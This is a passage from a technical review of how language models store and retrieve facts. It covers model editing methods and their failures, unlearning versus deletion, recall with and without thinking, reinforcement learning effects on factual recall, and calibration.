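Early results on single edits looked nearly perfect, partly because the tests were easy. In many of them, the model is given the earlier words of the correct answer as it writes each new one. If the new answer is "John Russell Hind", it receives "John Russell" and only has to add "Hind". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual evaluation with a more realistic one. On a set of everyday questions called QAEdit, the success rate for single edits dropped from 95.5% to 58.5% with ROME and from 94.2% to 33.3% with MEND, which uses a trained network to calculate the weight change.

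An edited model may write the new answer unaided but still choose the old one when offered both. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B with three recent methods and then gave the model a choice between the old and new answers. After editing with UltraEdit, the model wrote the new answer for 58.5% of the facts but chose it for only 37.3%, hardly more than the 33.7% before any editing. With RLEdit, the figures were 72.5% and 41.9%. Only AlphaEdit scored about the same on both tests, with 78.0% and 79.4%, but it also disturbed unrelated knowledge the most.

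Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. It fits the finding that a fine-tuned model may still accept an answer it no longer gives, although here the model had to choose one answer and often chose the old one.

They also edited the model to give the correct answers, then false ones, then the correct ones again. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the correct answer 79.4% of the time after the first round and 56.8% after the last. With RLEdit, the share fell from 41.9% to 27.8%. Reversing an edit with another edit therefore did not return the model to its earlier state.

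### Facts that should change with the edit

A single change in the world usually alters several facts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. The model should then also change its answer about the profession of Prince's sibling. And because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, it should name the new sibling when asked about the sibling of that label's founder.

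Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. *ChainEdit* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues with first testing them systematically in 2024, and describes logical consequences as the hardest kind. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new brother, Prince must also be that man's brother.

A direct edit changes the output for one key and does not work out what follows from the new fact. *SUIT* (2025) made 100 single edits with each of three methods and tested their consequences:

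| Kind of question | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences of the edit | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Facts about the new answer, such as the new sibling's profession | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| The edited fact with its subject described indirectly, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three zeros are surprising because the correct answer to those questions is the name that the edit introduced. They might also indicate a problem with that part of the test, so the rows above them are probably more reliable.

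Even modest scores on this benchmark may be inflated. *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 31.9% of the test questions, the answer appears word for word in the edited fact, so a model could get them right by copying.

Newer methods try to edit the affected facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports an average score 9.4% higher than the best earlier method's on 200 questions that require two to four steps of reasoning. The advantage was largest for four-step questions, at 15.8%. But the researchers counted a success whenever the new answer became more probable than the old one, and they gave every method the other changed facts in each chain. A developer would first have to find all the affected facts, which is much of the difficulty.

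### Hundreds and thousands of edits

Problems that are tolerable after one edit often become severe after many. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared a wide range of methods in which the model had to write its own answers. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason before answering. The retrieval method, SCR, leaves the weights unchanged and supplies new facts as text when a question calls for them.

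| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions | Questions that depend on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME, one edit | 36.0% | 42.0% | 3.0% | 18.0% |
| ROME, a series of edits | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit, one edit | 43.0% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 8.9% |
| AlphaEdit, a series of edits | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Retrieval, a series of edits | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

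ROME broke the model completely. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model still worked but could barely use the edited facts, and its score on unrelated questions fell by about half. Ren and colleagues also noticed that an edited model might start with the new answer, then return to the old fact as it reasoned.

They offer a geometric explanation. A model's internal state varies a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. For direction $i$, they divide the shift that an edit causes by the normal variation:

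$$R_i = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_i|}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the shift, and $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical variation over $n$ inputs before the edit. A shift of 0.02 is negligible where the state normally varies by 10, but twice the normal variation where it varies by 0.01. If repeated edits shift the state in the same direction, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of edits.

Larger ratios were associated with lower success on the edited facts for ROME (correlation −0.86) and MEMIT (−0.96). For AlphaEdit, the correlation was −0.20, which could easily be due to chance. The theory therefore explains sudden collapse better than it explains AlphaEdit's weaknesses, and Ren and colleagues present it as a hypothesis.

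The largest of these tests uses real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared snapshots of the database from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate copy of some weights, avoided collapse, but within 10,000 updates the model did no better than before editing.

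Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning did better than all the specialised editors. It worked well for about 100,000 updates, after which the model began to lose what it had learned. A second version blended each new set of LoRA weights into the earlier ones with a weight of 0.25 instead of replacing them. It learned more slowly at first but did better than the plain method as updates accumulated, with little forgetting.

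Retrieval was much more accurate than any method that changed the weights, although it could double the answer time. It still did poorly on questions that required two updated facts, because the system found both in only 10% of cases.

Collapse may not be inevitable. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports 500 successive edits to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each based on a passage of text. With two earlier methods, the model's scores on three language tasks fell almost to zero after 100 edits. With the new method, the scores stayed within about 1 point of the original throughout. But those tasks test skills such as judging whether a review is positive, so the scores are weak evidence about whether the model kept its other facts. The 500 edits are also only about a thousandth of the number in Thede and colleagues' test.

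### How later fine-tuning weakens edits

Developers often fine-tune a model again after correcting it, for example to prepare it for a new task. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, examined 254 combinations of models, editing methods, numbers of edits and kinds of fine-tuning. The later training data had nothing to do with the edited facts. These are the success rates after 1,000 edits to two of the older models:

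| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |

Models differ too much to expect a fixed rate of decay. Full fine-tuning removed most of the edits in Llama 2 but almost none in GPT-J. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they occupy directions that other knowledge hardly uses, so later training can overwrite them without increasing the training loss.

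When fine-tuning erased an edit, the model did not always return to its old answer. One edit had changed its answer about where the artist Laurent Cars worked from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", but after fine-tuning it answered "London". Edits tended to survive when the new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano", and were more likely to disappear when it was a rare term. A few edits that had failed at first began to work after fine-tuning, possibly because it had removed other edits that conflicted with them.

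Facts from pretraining seem to survive later fine-tuning better than edited facts do. Wen and Zhang edited facts in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, then fine-tuned it on web text, film reviews and other material. After editing, the model still gave about 80% of the unedited facts correctly, down from 100%, and fine-tuning hardly lowered that share further. The model lost considerably more of the edited facts during fine-tuning. This may be because the original facts appeared many times in different training texts, whereas each edit comes from a single calculation. The study does not test this explanation.

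Freezing the edited layers and fine-tuning the rest protected edits in one study but did more damage than fine-tuning every layer in another. Wen and Zhang found that GPT-2 XL kept edited facts about as well as original ones if they trained only the last few of its 48 layers. Cheng and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit. Edit success fell from 100% to 90.6% when they fine-tuned all the layers, but to 60.3% when they fine-tuned only the layers without edits. They think that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each, which disrupts how the layers work together. The studies used different models and editing methods, so a developer would have to test the edits again after every fine-tuning run.

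### Removing a fact

Sometimes a developer wants a model to lose a fact, such as a private person's address. The developer can filter the training data before pretraining, leaving out documents that contain the fact, or use unlearning, which changes the weights of a finished model so that it stops giving the information.

A model that stops giving an answer may still encode the fact. In the terms of the survey on knowledge boundaries, suppression moves a fact outside the outward boundary, while deletion would also move it outside the parametric boundary. Testers can show that suppression has failed by finding a wording that recovers the fact, but they cannot prove deletion because they cannot try every wording. A refusal is even weaker evidence of deletion, since a model may decline to state a fact that its weights still encode.

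In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues and by Davidson and colleagues, some trace of a fact remained after the model stopped giving it as an answer. Neither study tried to delete anything, and a method designed for removal might do better. But O'Neill and colleagues also cite earlier research in which supposedly deleted facts could still be recovered. Without strong evidence that a fact is gone, it is safer to describe unlearning as suppression.

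Filtering avoids this problem when it works, because a model cannot retain a fact that it never learned. But thorough filtering is difficult because the same information may appear in many documents and forms, and a model may be able to infer it from other facts. A strict filter also removes harmless text and the useful knowledge in it. Chang and colleagues did not test filtering, but their results suggest that a model might not learn a fact from a few missed mentions spaced widely in the training text.

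Filtering requires the developer to know before pretraining what the model should not learn, and a request to remove information after release would mean training a new model. Unlearning can handle such a request much sooner and with much less computation. But it changes weights that other facts depend on, so it may damage related knowledge, and the developer has to check after each later update that the information is still suppressed. A developer could reasonably filter out what it can identify in advance, use unlearning for later requests, and then leave that material out of the next full pretraining run.

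## Facts that are stored but not retrieved

A model can keep a fact in its weights and still fail to answer questions about it. Unlearning may be intended to cause this, but it can also happen by accident in ordinary training. For example, a model that learned a fact from statements may not produce it when a user asks for it in another form. Further training can fix this even if the new data contains nothing about the fact.

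### Practice with the form of a request

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated learning a fact from learning to retrieve it. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the capitals of invented countries:

1. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other saw the same facts in five forms: a statement, a label with a value ("Capital of A: B"), a question with its answer, a dialogue and an instruction.
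2. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Each fact came up about eleven times.
3. The researchers then asked for 300 of the new facts in eight forms. Apart from the plain statement, neither copy had met any of these forms in training.

| Form of the request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
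| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0% | 97.7% |

Both copies had clearly learned the new facts, but only the second could supply them as an item in a list, the form in the last row. The difference must come from the first stage, before either copy was trained on the new countries. Even with four times as much training in the second stage, the first copy stayed at 0% on the list form.

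Practice helped even when it used false facts. When the researchers paired each first-stage country with another country's capital, the model completed 63.9% of the list requests. When it practised on currencies instead of capitals, it completed 90.0%. But practice helped little with "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share almost no wording with the practised forms, so the model had learned to handle only certain kinds of request.

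A developer could also mix the practice into the new material. Writing 5% of the new facts in the five forms raised list retrieval of the other facts to 38.1%, and writing 20% that way raised it to 74.4%. Paraphrasing 5% of the facts as other statements had almost no effect (0.3%). For this purpose, a question or a labelled entry helps much more than another sentence restating the fact.

### The state just before the answer

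Retrieval depended mainly on the last few words of the request. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised the first copy's accuracy from 0% to 94.8%, while adding an unrelated passage before the request did not change which forms worked. Jang and colleagues therefore examined the model's internal state at the last position before the answer, which they call the context state.

They gave the model a list request and, at one layer, replaced its context state with the one the statement form produces. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap, from list to statement, lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. States taken from requests about a different country (95.1%) or a currency (94.6%) worked nearly as well. The new state must therefore have helped the model use what its weights already held, since a state from an unrelated request could not have supplied the answer.

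Much of the effect came from a single direction in the model's internal space. The researchers calculated it from prompts that do not mention capitals:

$$u = \bar{h}(\text{"The value of X is"}) - \bar{h}(\text{"The value of X:"}) \qquad h' = h + c\,u$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average context state over many countries, $h$ is the state for a failing request, and $c$ sets the size of the change. Adding $c\,u$ raised accuracy on the list form from 0% to 92.1%.

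The context state also matters while the model is learning. Jang and colleagues repeated the second stage with the same sentences, but shifted the context state towards the one that other request forms produce. They then tested the model without the shift on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate the shift. The model completed it correctly for 94.3% of the facts, compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10.0% after random shifts.

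The keys in the interference formula may explain this. If a key reflects the wording of a request as well as its subject, training on statements attaches the answer to a key that a list request does not produce. Jang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

The contrast between the two copies also appeared in three other models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but was sometimes weaker. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 60.3% of the list requests without any practice, presumably because its pretraining had included similar text. A commercial chatbot has been trained on far more kinds of request, so it is unlikely to fail as completely as Pythia did. Jang and colleagues expect larger models and instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests and good responses) to change the size of the effect.

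### Testing storage and recall separately

In a deployed model, nobody outside the company can control the training or inspect the weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, therefore devised a test that uses only the model's answers. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The questions are of three kinds:

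- Two test whether the model encodes the fact. The model receives the Wikipedia text up to the word "bassist" and has to continue it, or receives the same text followed by a question.
- Four test whether it knows the fact, without the text. Two of them ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each in a formal and a conversational wording.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

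The model answers each question eight times, with some randomness, and another model grades the answers. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade is:

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Let $\mathcal{E}_f$ be the two encoding questions about fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the four knowledge questions. The two definitions are then:

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

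One success is enough for encoding because it suggests that the information is in the weights. Knowledge requires success on all four questions because good recall should not depend on the wording or on which half of the fact the question supplies. The researchers always test encoding without thinking, so that the model has less chance to work out the answer. They test knowledge both with and without thinking.

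Every fact then falls into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

In the remaining combination, the model knows a fact without thinking but does not encode it. Calderon and colleagues attribute these cases, less than 0.5% of the total, to chance or grading errors and leave them out.

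They tested 13 models. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile. The "encoded" column is the sum of the next three columns, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
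| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 | 14.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
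| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that models then at the frontier, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encode 95 to 98% of the facts but cannot recall 25 to 33% without thinking. Thinking recovered 58% of the encoded facts that Gemini 3 Pro could not recall directly, and 64% for GPT-5. Across all the models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65% of such facts. Thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts a model did not encode.

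They also conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. Between the smallest and largest Gemma models, encoding failures fell from 85.2% to 23.1%, while recall failures rose from 13.0% to 31.6%. But the larger model had many more encoded facts to recall. Recall also improved considerably with size, as the share of encoded facts recalled directly rose from 6% to 47%.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

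Recall failures were much more common for less popular facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the fifth of Wikipedia pages with the fewest views and the fifth with the most. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the less popular facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the less popular and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking improved recall more for the less popular facts, which narrowed the gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

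The direction of the question matters too. Berglund and colleagues had already found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer when given B and asked for A, which they called the reversal curse. A language model learns to predict the next word, so a sentence that names the band Love and Money before its bassist, Bobby Paterson, trains the model to get from the band to the bassist but gives it no direct practice at the reverse.

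On WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed the order. In the multiple-choice versions, the models did no worse on reversed questions, and nine of the 13 did better. Calderon and colleagues argue that the models encode the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

This may go too far. The results show that the weights hold enough information to answer a reversed question, but not that they hold a separate link from the bassist to the band. If a multiple-choice question offers "Love and Money" as an answer, the model can start from that band and check whether Paterson belongs to it, which only requires the direction it learned. Thinking, which reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2, could work in a similar way by letting the model name possible bands first.

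### How far the benchmark supports the claim

The definitions create part of the gap between encoding and recall, because encoding requires one success in two tests and knowledge requires four in four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would count as encoding $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts but knowing only $0.9^4 = 66\%$ of them, despite being equally good at both kinds of question.

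Real results for the same fact are not independent, so this overstates the problem. GPT-5 passed all four knowledge questions for 65% of its encoded facts, but passed the two that follow the order of the source text for 82.9%. Requiring a pass on all four therefore accounts for about half of the apparent failures. The other half remain even when the question asks for the same answer as the encoding test and only the surrounding text is missing.

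Encoding is also inferred from the model's behaviour. The prompt includes an average of 116 words of the source text, which might help the model guess the answer. The researchers chose facts that are hard to guess, and the smallest Gemma model passed the test for only 14.3% of them, so the text alone is not enough to answer most of the questions. But a stronger model may guess better from the same text, in which case the figure of 95 to 98% is somewhat too high.

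Calderon and colleagues checked several of their other choices:

- They tried five other thresholds in place of 0.5. Even at 0.99, the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts. At every threshold, more than 10% of facts were known only with thinking.
- They had GPT-5 regrade 4,160 answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro had graded. The two agreed on 98.2%.
- They tried three ways of treating answers that were vague or only partly right, with little effect on the profiles.
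- They estimated how much the results would vary with eight answers per question. The 90% interval was less than 1 percentage point wide.
- They inspected 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 with poor questions. In a further sample of 50 difficult facts, they found three errors.
- They repeated the comparison of reversed questions without limiting it to encoded facts, and again while comparing only answers of the same type. Reversed questions remained harder to answer and no such disadvantage appeared in multiple choice.

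They also found no significant difference between the formal and conversational wordings in any of 104 comparisons. These comparisons used overall scores, so they do not necessarily contradict Jang and colleagues. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording can leave an average almost unchanged while the model gains some answers and loses others.

These checks don't show that the result holds beyond Wikipedia. The facts come from the opening paragraphs of its pages, which developers are likely to include in the training text, and the selection process discarded any fact for which a web search suggested several answers. Even the "rare" facts are about subjects that have a Wikipedia page. WikiProfile therefore provides little evidence about facts such as those in a company's internal documents or the name of a village councillor. For such facts, the main problem is probably still that the model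 hasn't stored them, since Li found that accuracy on obscure facts keeps rising with the number of parameters.

### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

A test based on answers can also miss facts that are in the weights, which Gekhman and colleagues call "hidden knowledge". They measured it with the ranking score from *Inside-Out* described in the first section, comparing rankings based on output probabilities with rankings from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. They trained the classifier on separate questions so that it could not learn the test answers.

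The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, the classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones 40% more often than the best method based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The classifier still ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer.

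This kind of knowledge is hard to use. When the researchers generated 1,000 answers and let the classifier choose one, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. The study used one wording for each question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some knowledge that looks hidden might appear given the right context.

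### What thinking adds

Turning thinking on does not change a model's weights, so any fact it brings out was already stored there, unless the model guessed it or worked it out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied three models that can answer with or without thinking. They measured how often at least one of $k$ answers was correct. If each answer to a question has a chance $p$ of being right, this is:

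$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@100 is 63%. The advantage of thinking often grew as $k$ increased. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, its advantage should have shrunk, because the model would find those answers without thinking with enough attempts. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 short factual questions, thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score at some values of $k$.

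This is surprising because about 90% of the questions need only one fact, which leaves little to reason about. Questions that the benchmark labels as requiring several steps or reasoning did not benefit more than the others, although there were too few of them for a firm comparison. The researchers found two other reasons thinking helps.

The first is extra computation. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, raised accuracy to 26.2%, from 20.6% without thinking, even though the repeated text contained no information. A single "Let me think." helped less. Repetition beyond about 2,000 tokens brought no further gain and eventually lowered accuracy, and no amount of it matched real thinking.

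The second is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to find. Gemini wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal when thinking was turned off, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from such lists, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. The model got most of the benefit of thinking this way, and it answered the Nepal question correctly.

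The related facts a model recalls can also be wrong. When every fact that Gemini recalled while thinking was correct, its final answer on SimpleQA Verified was right 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Choosing only answers with correct supporting facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, but someone would have to check those facts.

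Thinking seems to work best in models trained for it. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, such models gave the right answer more consistently when thinking. The three largest Gemma 3 models, which were only told to reason step by step, became more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts but less likely to give it nearly every time.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Training can produce a similar improvement without any thinking. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on three models that had to answer immediately, and rewarded only correct answers. The researchers removed every test question that shared a fact with the training set. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

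| Model | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 29.5% | 46.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4% | 23.7% | 34.1% |

Reinforcement learning raised scores across the tests by an average of about 27% relative to the original scores. Some of this gain could come from the model learning what sort of answer to give for a particular set of questions, but training on one set also improved scores on others, apart from SimpleQA.

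To find out where the new correct answers came from, the researchers had the original models answer each test question 128 times. Of the questions the models had first got wrong, training corrected about 84% of those where the right answer had appeared at least 65 times, about 52% where it had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6 to 13% where it had never appeared. Training may not have added new facts even in the last group, since an answer with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt has a 28% chance of never appearing in 128 attempts. Given 256 attempts, the original models found nearly as many correct answers as the trained ones.

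The most useful training questions were those the model had failed in all 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full improvement. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces itself, whereas in fine-tuning the developer supplies the answer. The result therefore does not contradict the earlier finding that fine-tuning on Unknown facts does harm.

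For the same reason, the method did not help with SimpleQA, where Llama scored 5.4% before training and 4.7% afterwards. This result does not show whether the models lack those facts or produce them too rarely for training to reinforce.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tried more directly to rule out new information as the explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large collection of text. They then tested it on facts that are common in that text but the model had failed to give in three attempts. The training and test sets shared no relations, meaning kinds of link between a subject and its answer. Reinforcement learning raised the test score from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.96%.

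The starting score is zero only because the researchers selected questions the model had failed, and the model might get a few right on another attempt without any training. The low score after supervised fine-tuning suggests that luck explains little of the 10.1%, although that score could also be low because fine-tuning made recall worse.

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the benefit comes from training on the model's own latest answers. Fine-tuning on correct answers the model wrote before training gave a score of 2.4%. Collecting new answers throughout training raised the score to 9.6%, almost as high as with reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues agree that new answers help, but in their experiments a similar method did clearly worse than reinforcement learning, scoring 36.7% against 46.4% for Llama on Natural Questions. They think the model must also learn from its wrong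 answers.

Reinforcement learning can also improve how a model thinks about factual questions. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on trivia questions with thinking turned on. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on other trivia questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. It also rose from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA, but that could be due to chance. Ma and Hewitt did not see a consistent improvement in the thinking itself, and the trained model often just reached the right answer sooner.

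### Reading scores before and after post-training

Given these results, a model that scores higher on a closed-book test after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning may have learned no new facts. In the terms of the first section, post-training can move the outward boundary, which contains the facts a tester can observe, without moving the parametric boundary much. A lower score may mean that facts have become harder to recall rather than that they were lost. O'Neill and colleagues' likelihood measurements suggest the same about facts that seemed forgotten.

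A better prompt can sometimes show that a model has stored information it failed to retrieve. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason, to identify medical codes from four options. R1 led by 23.7 points when both had to answer directly. The lead fell to 7.5 points when the researchers prompted both models to go through the code system first, from chapter to range to individual code. Much of the information that V3 seemed to lack was therefore already in its weights.

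The remedy depends on whether the model encodes the fact. If it doesn't, the developer has to train it on more text or supply the fact in the prompt. If the model encodes the fact but cannot recall it, the developer can try letting it think before it answers, reinforcement learning, or practice with the forms of request that users are likely to make. Training it on the same statement again may not help, as Pythia's 0% on list requests shows.

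## Whether a model still knows what it does not know

If a model lacks a fact and has no outside help, its best answer is that it does not know. To give that answer at the right times, it has to tell the questions it can answer from those it cannot. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) calls this ability self-knowledge. An update can change self-knowledge and factual knowledge separately. For example, a model may learn a fact but still decline to state it, or lose a fact but still answer as confidently as before.

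In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) show that a model can know less than another yet better judge whether its answers are right. They replaced names in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184 and pretrained small models on the result. These models scored close to chance on closed-book questions, but their confidence matched their accuracy better than that of ordinary models trained on the unaltered text. When asked to answer Natural Questions from retrieved documents, they declined 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the ordinary models, and scored higher.

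### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%. In the same way, if $c$ is a model's confidence in an answer, perfect calibration means:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

To measure the departure from this, testers usually group answers by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

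$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. In this invented example, an update makes a model forget some facts without changing its confidence:

| Confidence | Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Gap after |
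|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 35 | 20 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 15 | 10 points |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 6 | 0 points |

The error is zero before the update and $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.13$ after it.

A model can have a low error even if its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Before the update, the model got 69 of the 100 questions right, so it would also have had an error of zero if it had been 69% confident in every answer. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

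*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a model gives its likelier responses too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training can easily find such a simple change. The argument covers only a weak form of calibration, which compares total probabilities above a single threshold.

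A calibrated model will still make things up if it has to answer. If it has never seen a person's birthday, it spreads its probability over many dates, and whichever it produces is probably wrong. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, a pretrained model's error rate satisfies:

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

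Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\text{sr}$ is the share whose fact appears only once, $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and $\delta$ is the miscalibration. With 100 million examples, $\text{sr} = 20\%$, and $\delta = 0$, the model must get at least 18% wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that a finished system can avoid such errors by abstaining.

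### Signals of uncertainty

A model's confidence can come from several sources. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* covers the main ones:

- Answer probability. The tester reads off the probability of the answer's tokens. Many commercial systems don't reveal it, and it can be low just because the answer has several wordings.
- Agreement across samples. The tester asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers mean the same thing.
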